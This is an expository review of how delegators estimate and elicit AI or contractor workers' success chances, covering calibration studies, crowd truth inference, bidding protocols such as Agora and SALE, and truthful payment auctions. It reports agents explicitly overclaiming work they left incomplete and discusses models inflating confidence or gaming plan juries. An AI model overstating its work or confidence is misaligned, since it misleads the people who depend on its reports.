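The approach that takes the least work is to predict a new subtask's difficulty from its description and from results on similar subtasks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested this on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. One useful predictor was how uncertain language models were about each next word in a written analysis of the task. They estimate that prediction takes about one twenty-fifth as much text processing as running ten attempts per task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the method had learned from other tasks in the same benchmark, and 0.23 for an unfamiliar benchmark. These predictions are useful for sorting a long list of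 subtasks, but far too inaccurate to determine whether worker 2's figure is 0.9 or 0.8.

They also show that AUROC can make a poor predictor look good. A predictor that treated every task as equally difficult still scored 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A delegator who wants to know which subtasks are hard should compare predictions for the same worker, or for subtasks of the same kind. A task that looks familiar can also be unexpectedly easy or hard. Some tasks are easy only because the model was trained on them, and others are impossible because of a fault in the set-up.

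### What a stated confidence is worth

Asking a worker how likely it is to succeed takes almost no effort, and the worker may know things that are not in its record. A worker is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, it completes about 70% of the subtasks that it gives a 70% chance of completing. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, the delegator groups the forecasts into bands by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each band, and averages these differences, weighting each by its band's share of the forecasts.

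Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to solve them. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87 forecasts to compare with the results.

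| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of about 0.51. The forecasts implied that the model would solve about 54 problems, and it solved 9. Proving nine new theorems is remarkable, but a delegator that had budgeted for 54 would have wasted most of its money.

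The forecasts were still useful for choosing among the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, compared with 7% of the rest. The AUROC was 0.71. A low ECE does not make forecasts useful. If the model had given every problem a probability of 0.103, its ECE would have been zero, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone choose.

Part of the gap may come from how the model chose the problems. Anyone who picks the items they rate most highly will tend to pick ones they have overrated. Similarly, a delegator that gives each subtask to whichever worker states the highest probability of success will tend to choose workers who have overestimated their chances, even if the workers' errors average zero.

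### Can AI models forecast their own success?

Overconfidence also appears on more routine work, including tasks with many steps. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 software tasks that typically required changing several files. Before the work began, a second copy of the model, which could read the code but not run anything, estimated the chance of success. Other copies judged the finished work, either reviewing it normally or looking for bugs first.

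| Model | Actual success | Forecast before starting | After a normal review | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The forecasts made before starting ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after a normal review, although the sample was too small to be sure. The earlier forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, not far above guessing.

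If the delegator has enough past results, it can correct overconfidence by adjusting the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve from stated to actual success for GPT's normal reviews and reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. Looking for bugs reduced it only to 0.30. But this adjustment cannot improve the ranking. The AUROC for those normal reviews was 0.58, so the corrected forecasts can be little more informative than the model's overall success rate of about a third.

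Weaker models tend to be more overconfident, which is a problem for a delegator hoping to save money by using them. In *Blind Spots*, the large model GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident and the small Qwen3.5-9B was the most. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder of the two sets of terminal tasks, but not by enough, and their errors grew by two or three points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

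Progress through a task does not reliably improve the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every action on 499 software repair tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that newer models usually became less confident during the work. Their confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a delegator could not have used the drop to decide which attempts to stop.

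Some models benefit from seeing their own failures. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models could decline a contract and could see the results of their earlier ones. Half the contracts were within each model's ability, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. After nine contracts, every model still gave itself a better than even chance of success. The improvement came mainly from declining more contracts, and the models got little better at telling good contracts from bad. Their decisions were reasonable given their forecasts of success, so their poor choices came from inaccurate forecasts.

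Training can improve calibration further. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for forecasts that matched the eventual outcome of a long task. Its ECE on simulated household tasks fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but was worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. The first skill matters more for choosing a worker, because no attempt exists yet.

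In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger model. One trained version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but 21% of its individual choices were wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices cut this to about 12%. The delegator also has to check that the training has not made the worker less capable, because models that learned by imitating the correct choice, without any reasoning, kept on average only a third of their maths performance.

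A worker's account of its finished work also needs checking. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed large collections of files. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable left 128 reviews incomplete, and in 87 of them they explicitly overstated what they had done. If the delegator records such claims, the worker's overconfidence inflates its track record.

### Reports from other people

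Other customers may know how a worker performs. Ramchurn and colleagues combine their estimates with the worker's own and the delegator's into a single figure, which they call *trust*:

trust = w₁ × η₁ + w₂ × η₂ + …,

where each η is one party's estimate of the worker's success probability and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose PoorRender, the overconfident firm from their example, would charge the film company its cost of 100 and claims a success probability of 0.95. Another studio estimates 0.6, and the film company's own experience suggests 0.5. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, trust is 0.62 and the expected surplus is 86. If the company had relied on the firm's own claim, the surplus would have looked like 185, and PoorRender would have beaten worker 2.

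If everyone has the same standard for success, it is natural to weight each estimate by the number of jobs behind it. A company that has seen 7 successes in 10 jobs and hears from another customer of 45 in 50 should give its own estimate a weight of one sixth and the other customer's five sixths. The result is 0.87, the same as from the Beta(7, 3) prior, which treats general knowledge about contractors as a report on ten jobs. If two customers are repeating the same story, the company should count it only once.

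Ramchurn and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reports from people whose standards are closer to the delegator's. This helps, but cannot fully correct for different standards. A website owner may correctly report that 95% of PoorRender's images were good enough for a website, but no weight can convert that figure into the success rate for feature films. Reports of the images' resolution and number of faults would be more useful, because the company could apply its own standard to them. The company should also agree on a test with the worker before the job starts. PoorRender is sincere, so a payment that rewards honesty would not by itself correct its mistaken idea of success.

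Khaitan and colleagues found a mathematical version of this problem. Two of the model's answers were correct for the questions as written but exploited missing conditions, so they did not solve the problems that mathematicians had intended. Counting them as successes would have raised the number solved from 9 to 11.

Asking others takes time, and they may have reasons to mislead. Rival contractors gain if the company distrusts their competitors, so their honesty may depend on how the company pays them. Customers can overreact to one bad experience, and Tomašev and colleagues note that people quickly lose trust in automated systems after an unexpected error. One more failure should lower the beta estimate for the contractor with 45 successes in 50 only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85.

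### Judging workers without knowing the answers

Sometimes nobody can check whether a worker was right. Dawid and Skene (1979) faced this problem with patients' medical records. Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, shows how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers. The same problem arises in crowdsourcing, where many people do small tasks online. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, describes a common solution, which is to give each task to several workers and infer the correct answer from their responses.

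Workers' ability can be estimated from how often they agree. Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently, and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Workers 1 and 2 will agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Each of these equals the product of the two workers' accuracies after the same adjustment. Worker 1's adjusted accuracy is therefore the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8, so its actual accuracy is 90%. The calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it does assume that the workers do better than chance.

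With more workers and more possible answers, the usual method, described in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014), starts with random error rates for the workers, uses them to estimate which answers are correct, uses those answers to improve the error rates, and repeats until the estimates settle. It can settle on the wrong solution, though in practice it usually does not.

Researchers now apply these methods to AI models, treating each one as a worker. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares two of the methods, Dawid and Skene's model and the later GLAD. Dawid and Skene's model describes which mistakes each worker tends to make, such as always scoring too high. GLAD gives each worker a single ability level and each item a single difficulty level, much like an item-response model.

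The calculation's weak point is its assumption that workers make mistakes independently. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that AI models often share training data, so they may make the same mistakes. If workers 2 and 3 in the example shared enough mistakes to agree on 80% of the questions, the calculation would put their accuracies at 97% and 82%, and worker 1, who is actually the best, would appear to be the worst at 75%. Even a few known answers can improve the estimates substantially. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that when AI models act as judges, using these answers to correct every judge's scores is usually better than dropping the least accurate judges.

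These methods suit subtasks such as labelling, where several workers' answers are easy to compare. They are expensive when each answer takes days of work, and they do not help with rendered films, where two good results may look quite different.

### Signs that the estimates are wrong

The simplest way to check a worker's stated probabilities is to add them up and compare the total with its number of successes. If a worker states 0.9 for each of 50 subtasks, it should complete about 45. If those probabilities were accurate and the results independent, it would complete 40 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. The delegator should keep checking, because a new version of the worker or a move to harder subtasks can make an old correction wrong.

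Another warning sign is a ranking that changes with the kind of subtask. In the item-response models described above, the worker with more ability is more likely to succeed at every task. If one contractor is clearly better at animation and another at still images, a single ability score cannot describe them both, and the delegator needs separate scores for the two skills. It should first check that it has enough results, since workers with similar abilities will often swap ranks by chance.

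A record without failures may mean only that the work was easy. Suppose two workers have each done ten easy tasks, and their abilities are two and four units above the tasks' difficulty. The weaker worker has a 28% chance of a perfect record, and the stronger has an 83% chance. On tasks three units harder, the weaker would succeed 27% of the time and the stronger 73%. If both have perfect records, the delegator cannot tell which is stronger until it gives them harder tasks.

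## Choosing a worker by announcement and bids

The delegator can announce the subtask and let the workers respond, instead of estimating every worker's chances of success itself. This is simplest when the workers work toward the same goal as the delegator, as a company's servers or the AI models inside one program usually do.

### The Contract Net protocol

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) designed a bidding procedure for networks of computers in which no single machine has enough information to solve the whole problem. Any machine can be the delegator for one subtask and a worker on another. A worker can also split its subtask and announce the parts, becoming their delegator.

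Smith's example is a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some machines have plenty of computing power but no sensors, so they need other machines to supply readings. They find them in four steps:

1. **Announcement.** The delegator briefly describes the subtask, states who may bid (here, only machines with sensors in a certain area), lists what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
2. **Bid.** Each eligible worker ranks the announcements it has received, in this case by its distance from the delegator. When it is free, it bids on the one it prefers, giving its position and a list of its sensors.
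3. **Award.** The delegator chooses a group of workers that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and tells each one which sensors to use.
4. **Report.** The workers collect the data and send back the results.

The delegator and workers choose each other, and their criteria may differ. The delegator selects workers to spread sensors over its whole area, while each worker favors a nearby delegator so that communication is reliable. Smith points out that a single priority number for each subtask would not be enough, because the machines may assess importance differently.

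In the general procedure, the delegator awards the subtask as soon as it receives a satisfactory bid, even if the deadline has not passed. This saves time but may mean missing a better bid. A bid that arrives too late does little harm, since at worst the subtask goes to a less suitable worker.

The main drawback is the amount of communication. In *COALESCE*, Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025) note that the messages can congest a large network, and that the basic protocol handles failed subtasks only crudely. The eligibility rules reduce the number of messages by stopping unsuitable workers from bidding. The delegator can also send the announcement only to workers it considers likely candidates, though it may then overlook a good one.

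### What a bid can contain

The bids in Smith's example contain facts about position and equipment. A bid can also include a request, such as when a machine lacks a program needed for the subtask and asks the delegator to send it with the award. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market for AI agents, a bid consists of a price and a written proposal. In other systems, workers report their confidence, expected cost or plan.

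The delegator can check some of these more easily than others. It can verify a list of equipment immediately, but it needs many results to judge whether a worker's stated confidence is accurate. It can read a plan before work begins but cannot be sure the worker can carry it out.

If a subtask gets no bids, every worker may be busy, the subtask may be too hard, or the reward may be too low. *Diagon* raises the reward for a subtask that gets no bids until an agent accepts it.

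### When asking is better than looking up

Some facts about a worker rarely change, so it can publish them once. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which Bhatt and colleagues describe, an AI agent has a "card", a short file that lists its skills and how to contact it. Asking for bids is better when the worker knows more than the delegator about its current load or its fit for the subtask. In the Contract Net, a worker bids only when it is free, so a bid is evidence that the worker is available.

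*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simple model to show the value of knowing which workers suit a subtask. In the model, each worker can correctly predict whether it will succeed, so the delegator can choose the cheapest capable worker.

The film company chooses worker 2 based on average success probabilities and expects a surplus of 120. Suppose instead that each worker can inspect a batch of images and tell whether it can do the batch, and that the workers' chances of success are independent. Worker 1 can do half of all batches, with a surplus of 200 each. Worker 2 gets the 45% of batches that it can do and worker 1 cannot, with a surplus of 150. Worker 3 does the remaining 5%, with a surplus of 100. The average surplus is 172.5, so asking the workers is worth 52.5 per batch, minus the cost of inspecting the images and preparing the bids.

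Asking workers can help much less when their knowledge is less reliable. Suppose only worker 1 can judge its fit for the batch, and it is right 80% of the time. If it expects to succeed, its surplus is 140 and it should get the batch; otherwise, worker 2 should. The average surplus is 130, only 10 more than without asking. If worker 1 is right 70% of the time, its surplus after a favourable answer is 110, below worker 2's 120, so asking gains nothing. Asking is also useless if workers only repeat their average success rates, which the delegator could have looked up.

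Fradkin and Krishnan asked six AI models, all since superseded, to forecast their success on 93 software repair tasks. The models' average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%, but their actual success rates were all between 75% and 81%. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made better forecasts than a constant figure equal to the average success rate. GPT-5.2 was underconfident, forecasting 63% on average but succeeding 81% of the time.

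The models were even worse at forecasting how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000. Giving each model a summary of its results on the other tasks reduced the expected calibration error from 0.107 to 0.062. However, the delegator would already have those results and could use them without asking for a bid.

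### The winner's curse

Choosing the worker that reports the highest chance of success tends to favour one that has overestimated itself, an effect known as the *winner's curse*. Suppose three workers each have a success probability of 0.8, and each reports it with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest report is then too high by about 0.085 on average. The average overstatement is 0.056 with two workers, 0.116 with five and 0.154 with ten.

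If the images are worth 300 and an attempt costs each contractor 150, the true surplus is 90 whichever contractor wins, but the surplus calculated from the highest report averages 115. Suppose the company could also hire worker 3 from the running example, which offers a certain surplus of 100. About three times in four, the contractor with the highest report will look better than worker 3, and the company will lose 10 by choosing that contractor.

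If the delegator knows that the workers are equally able, it can subtract 0.085 from the highest report to get an estimate that is right on average. It should then choose by cost, because the differences between the reports are only noise. Usually the workers do differ, and the delegator should move each report towards the average for workers of that type:

corrected estimate = m + k × (r − m), where k = s² / (s² + e²).

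Here r is the worker's report, m is the average success probability, s is the standard deviation of the workers' true success probabilities, and e is the standard deviation of their errors. If s and e are both 0.1, k is one half, so when m is 0.8, a report of 0.9 is corrected to 0.85. If the bell curve and the values of m, s and e are right, the highest corrected estimate is not overstated on average, however many workers bid.

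A worker's reports need a larger correction when they are less accurate. Suppose one worker has a true success probability of 0.85 and always reports it correctly, while another has a true success probability of 0.75 and reports it with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. If their costs are equal and the delegator does not correct the reports, the weaker worker wins 31% of the time.

The delegator should also consider the losing bids. If three similar contractors report 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65 for the same images, they may disagree about how hard the job is rather than about their own ability. In that case, the best estimate for all three is close to the average, 0.75.

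Some workers consistently overstate or understate their chances, in addition to making random errors. Fradkin and Krishnan used each model's forecasts to calculate its break-even payment, then compared this with randomly chosen price limits. Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 84.6% of these simulated auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both had solved 80.6% of the tasks.

### Agora: bidding with corrected confidence

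*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) runs an auction among AI models and uses past results to correct the confidence they state. A planning model splits a question into at most four steps, and the program merges closely connected steps into *task units*, each of which goes to one model. Merging avoids awarding two steps separately when one worker should do both. Another way to handle this is to let workers bid on bundles of subtasks.

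Each model outputs a confidence from 0 to 1 for a task unit. Zhou and colleagues convert this into an estimated success probability using results on public test questions, with a separate correction for each group of similar questions. If the program can check answers, for example by running software tests, it keeps adjusting the corrections as results arrive.

The model with the highest bid wins, where

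bid = p^γ − β × C.

In this formula, p is the corrected confidence and C is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the worker's price and slowness. The number β sets how much C matters. The exponent γ is at most 1, and values below 1 reduce the importance of small differences between high probabilities, such as 0.95 and 0.99.

If γ is 1 and β × C equals the worker's cost divided by the subtask's value, the formula ranks workers by expected surplus. A smaller γ can change the ranking. With γ at 0.5, the film company's three contractors would score 0.37, 0.45 and 0.33. Worker 2 still wins, but worker 1 now ranks above worker 3, although worker 1's expected surplus is half of worker 3's. Agora also uses the same β for every task unit in a run, so it does not spend more on the units that matter most.

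Zhou and colleagues compared the auction with a strong single model on five benchmarks, with and without the confidence correction. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Strong single model | Auction, uncorrected confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
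| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (maths with pictures) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than the single model on four of the five benchmarks without the correction and better on all five with it, though by only 0.2 points on SciCode. Zhou and colleagues think the correction was less effective on SciCode because they had developed it on competition programming, not scientific code.

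Some of the other gains are also weak evidence for bidding. AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement amounts to about one problem, and the single model's score comes from an outside evaluation. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the questions into steps raised the score from 68.1 to 70.0 before any auction took place. The final score of 71.9 depended on giving the program the correct answers as feedback. Without them the score was 70.7, which leaves only 0.7 points for the auction.

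SPIQA is better evidence, because the benchmark divides each question into finding the relevant material and reasoning about it. The two competing models also had different strengths. Grok found the right material 85% of the time and Qwen 67%, but Qwen did better on strictly graded reasoning. The auction assigned Grok 81% of the retrieval steps and Qwen the harder 32% of the reasoning steps. On those reasoning steps, Qwen scored 64.2 and Grok 53.2.

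In a further test on 500 multi-step questions, asking the models for bids added little over simply looking up the most similar earlier question. The corrected auction scored 54.3 on a measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, and the lookup method, which asked the models nothing, scored 54.1. The uncorrected auction scored 51.4, choosing a model at random for each step scored 50.4, and the strong single model scored 44.1.

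Agora makes no payments, so nothing enforces honesty. If a developer trained a model to express more confidence to win work, a correction based on the model's earlier behaviour would not account for the change. A correction regularly updated with new results would eventually account for it, but only where the program can check answers. Payments based on results or on a rival's bid can make exaggeration unprofitable.

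### SALE: bidding with plans

A short plan shows how a worker intends to do the subtask, which a confidence figure does not. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask AI models to bid with such plans. They developed the system, called SALE, at Meta and tested it with four Qwen3 models, which range from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cost $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens.

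SALE gives each plan a cost and a value:

cost = w₁ × price per token × length of the plan

value = w₂ × entropy + the weighted sum of the jury's scores.

The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins. The formula includes plan length because longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. Entropy measures how unpredictable the plan's wording is, on average, to the model writing it. Alazraki and colleagues use it as a sign that the plan contains information rather than repetition. All four models, including the bidder, serve on the jury, and each scores the plan from 0 to 5.

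Models cheaper than the provisional winner then enter a second round. Each receives pairs of winning and losing plans from up to eight similar past tasks and submits a revised plan. If the best revised plan beats the provisional winner's score, the model that submitted it gets the task.

The test used 753 tasks (354 in web search and 399 in coding) that take people from a few seconds to an hour. For comparison, Alazraki and colleagues trained three routers, which choose a model based on the task description without asking for a plan.

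| Method | Search tasks solved | Price per million tokens | Coding tasks solved | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model alone | 63.8% | $0.36 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| WTP router | 62.4% | $0.32 | 50.1% | $0.11 |
| CARROT router | 61.3% | $0.28 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| TO-Router | 63.0% | $0.33 | 58.4% | $0.36 |
| SALE, first round only | 66.4% | $0.24 | 59.9% | $0.27 |
| SALE, both rounds | 67.3% | $0.21 | 61.1% | $0.27 |

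SALE solved 3.5 percentage points more of the search tasks and 2.7 points more of the coding tasks than the largest model, and lowered the cost by 35% overall. The auction used less than 1% of the tokens. None of the routers solved more tasks than the largest model alone.

SALE can beat the largest model because smaller models sometimes succeed on tasks where the largest one fails, and the plans can show why. One task was to count the studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2000 to 2009. The largest model planned to find out when she died and exclude any albums released later that year, and its answer was wrong. A smaller model answered correctly with a simpler plan, which was to list the albums and count them.

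The comparison may understate how well routers can do, because Alazraki and colleagues trained them on only 68 search tasks and 88 coding tasks, the same sets they used to set SALE's weights. Most of those tasks were easy, while the test included many hard ones. A router trained on thousands of relevant results might do much better.

The cost figures are also average prices per token, so they match the change in total spending only if the models use similar numbers of tokens. The larger models tended to use fewer tokens on easy tasks, so the true saving on those tasks is probably smaller. But SALE could also have saved more, because the smallest model could have solved 61% of the search tasks that SALE gave to the largest.

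### Could workers game the plans?

The Qwen3 models had no stake in winning, so the test does not show how SALE would work with self-interested workers. Fradkin and Krishnan do not consider SALE a true market, because the models do not set prices based on their own expected success and cost under rules that reward honesty.

Plan length would be the easiest part to exploit, since a worker can write a shorter plan without doing less work. Even among models with no reason to do this, the correlation between plan length and the cost of the work was only 0.36 to 0.39. The delegator could use each worker's past costs instead, if it has enough of them.

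A worker could also write plans that appeal to the jury but do not work. The jury's scores had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 with those of human experts who read the same plans, but only 0.36 with actual success. A juror that is also bidding could give its rivals low scores and itself a high one. When Alazraki and colleagues used only the models' scores for their own plans, the share of coding tasks solved fell from 61.1% to 48.7%, because the smaller models rated themselves too highly. But excluding bidders from judging their own plans reduced the share of search tasks solved from 67.3% to 64.1%.

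The second round could teach workers to win auctions without getting better at the work. SALE's memory records which plans won, not which tasks succeeded, and its instructions call for "a winning plan". Alazraki and colleagues chose this approach because reliable information about success is often unavailable. It seems to have done no harm in their test, where the second round slightly increased the number of tasks solved and the revised plans often added tests or cross-checks. The smallest model's share of search tasks also rose from 3.7% early in the test to 11.1% by the end. If workers were self-interested, the delegator would need to check a sample of results to make sure that better scores still meant better work.

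### Would the results hold for stronger models?

The largest model in SALE's test is far weaker than today's best models. Alazraki and colleagues also tried the auction with Google's Gemma 3 models, and it gave 80% of the hardest coding tasks to the largest of them. When they added a Llama model and a Ministral model to the original group, both won a reasonable share of the work. But these two extra tests measured only which models got the tasks, not how many they solved.

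SALE's gains depend on large price differences and on cheaper models succeeding where the most expensive one fails. If one model is best at everything and cheap enough, an auction is unnecessary. Among the stronger models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested, choosing well could still help. On 50 tasks that all six models attempted, the best single model solved 37, while choosing the right model for each task would have solved 42. But the models' forecasts were too inaccurate to capture much of this kind of gain.

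Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports that bidding models averaged 7.2 out of 10 on 15 hand-written tasks, at a cost of $1.34. A strong model working alone also averaged 7.2 but cost $1.69, while a model that delegated to three others averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33. The sample is small, and part of the bidders' advantage came from retrying failed tasks.

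## Paying self-interested workers so that they report honestly

Most bidders in the auctions described so far were AI models that gained nothing by winning. A contractor gains by winning, so it may exaggerate its ability or its costs. The delegator can remove this incentive by choosing a payment rule that makes honest reports the most profitable.

### The second-price auction

Suppose the film company's three contractors never fail, so the company only needs to learn their costs, which are 100, 150 and 200. If the company pays the lowest bidder its bid, worker 1 will bid more than 100. How much more depends on its guess about worker 2's bid. If it guesses too high and bids more than worker 2, it loses the job even though its cost is the lowest.

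In a *reverse second-price auction*, or Vickrey auction, the bidders are sellers, and the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. In the version that Porter and colleagues describe, the company sets a ceiling of 300, the value of the images, and the winner receives 300 if nobody else bids below it. Worker 1 wins with a bid of 100 and receives the second-lowest bid, 150.

A worker's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives. Worker 1 gets 150 for any bid below 150, so raising its bid can't increase its payment and could lose it the job. Worker 3 could win by bidding 90, but it would receive 100 for work that costs it 200. Each worker therefore does best by bidding its true cost, whatever the others bid.

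This auction is the simplest of the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanisms. These mechanisms choose the assignment with the highest total surplus according to the reports, and pay each worker the difference it makes to everyone else. With worker 1, the company gets images worth 300 and the other contractors have no costs. Without worker 1, worker 2 would do the job, and everyone else would gain 300 − 150 = 150. Worker 1 is therefore paid the difference, 300 − 150 = 150.

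### When the winner may fail

In the original example, the workers' success probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The obvious extension is to ask each worker for its probability as well as its cost, and to pay the winner its expected value to the company minus the largest surplus available without it. If everyone is honest, worker 2 wins and receives 270 − 100 = 170.

Ramchurn and colleagues show how this goes wrong. If worker 1 claims that it is certain to succeed, its surplus appears to be 200, more than worker 2's 120. It wins the task and receives 300 − 120 = 180 whether or not it succeeds. It makes a profit of 80, while the company pays 180 for work worth 150 on average. This happens because the payment depends on the worker's own claim about its ability.

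Porter and colleagues replace the claim with the result. The winner receives

v × μ − H,

where v is the subtask's value, μ is 1 if the worker succeeds and 0 if it fails, and H is the highest expected surplus among the other workers' reports, or zero if none is positive. Losing workers receive nothing. A negative payment means that the worker pays the company.

| Payment based on | Winner | If it succeeds | If it fails | Expected payment | Expected profit |
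|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Worker 2, honest | 170 | 170 | 170 | 20 |
| Claims | Worker 1, claiming certainty | 180 | 180 | 180 | 80 |
| Results | Worker 2, honest | 200 | −100 | 170 | 20 |
| Results | Worker 1, claiming certainty | 180 | −120 | 30 | −70 |

A worker does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Let s = p × v − c be the worker's true expected surplus. If it wins, its expected payment is p × v − H and its cost is c, so its expected profit is s − H. If it loses, its profit is zero. Its own report changes neither s nor H, so it wants to win when s is greater than H and to lose when s is smaller. The company gives it the subtask when its *reported* surplus is greater than H, so an honest report always produces the result the worker prefers.

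The company keeps H, because it receives v × μ and pays v × μ − H. It gains 100 whether or not worker 2 succeeds, and worker 2 carries all the risk. If worker 2 were sincerely overconfident and its true success probability were 0.77, it would lose 19 on average, and the company would still gain 100. However, the task would have gone to the wrong worker, since worker 3 would then offer the larger surplus.

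Workers only have to report their surplus honestly, not their cost and chance of success separately. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) points out, for a similar rule, that two reports that imply the same surplus have the same effect. For example, Worker 2 could claim that it was certain to succeed at a cost of 180, and nothing would change. A company that wants an accurate forecast of success, for example to plan for failures, should therefore not rely on the winning bid for it.

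### Several subtasks at once

Porter and colleagues want a mechanism to have four properties. Honesty should be each worker's best strategy whatever the others report, an honest worker should never expect a loss, the delegator should never expect a loss, and the assignment should have the highest possible expected surplus. Their payment rule has all four properties for a single subtask. It keeps them for several subtasks whose values add up, because the delegator can apply the rule to each subtask separately.

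Porter and colleagues prove that no mechanism can guarantee all four properties when there are at least two workers and two subtasks and the value of a job can differ from the sum of its subtasks' values. Their proof, with its numbers multiplied by 100 here, uses a job worth 300 if both halves succeed and nothing otherwise. Each of two workers can do one half, never fails, and has a cost of either 0 or 200.

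If one worker's cost is 200 and the other's is 0, the job is worth doing, so the expensive worker must receive at least 200. When both costs are 0, either worker could claim a cost of 200 and receive at least that much, so the delegator must pay each of them at least 200 to keep them honest. It then pays at least 400 for a job worth 300. Under Porter and colleagues' own rule it would pay 600, because the job is worth nothing unless both workers take part. If the delegator accepts that it may lose money in this way, the rule keeps the other three properties.

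A different difficulty arises when subtasks depend on each other. If one worker can start only after another has succeeded, the second worker's costs depend on the first's real ability, which the first may have misreported. Porter and colleagues give the example of a parcel worth 20 on arrival. Two carriers handle one leg each, and each succeeds half the time at a cost of 1. The first carrier can also take a direct route, which succeeds one time in ten and also costs 1.

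The relay is the better plan. The second carrier receives 18 if the parcel arrives and pays 2 if it does not, even if the first carrier lost it. On average it makes 2.5. But if the first carrier is lying and always loses the parcel, the second always pays 2. It would do better to claim that it cannot do its leg, so honesty is no longer its best strategy for every possible report by the others.

A weaker guarantee is still possible. In an *ex-post equilibrium*, honesty is each worker's best strategy as long as the others are honest too, whatever their abilities and costs are. The table shows what Porter and colleagues prove for two or more workers and subtasks.

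| Situation | What no mechanism can guarantee | What their mechanisms achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Values add up, no dependence | – | All four properties |
| Values do not add up | All four together | All except protecting the delegator from an expected loss |
| Subtasks depend on each other | All four together | All except protecting the delegator, in ex-post equilibrium |
| Both complications | Honesty whatever others report, no expected loss for workers, and the best assignment | The same three, in ex-post equilibrium |
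| Both, but the delegator can verify costs | – | All four, in ex-post equilibrium |

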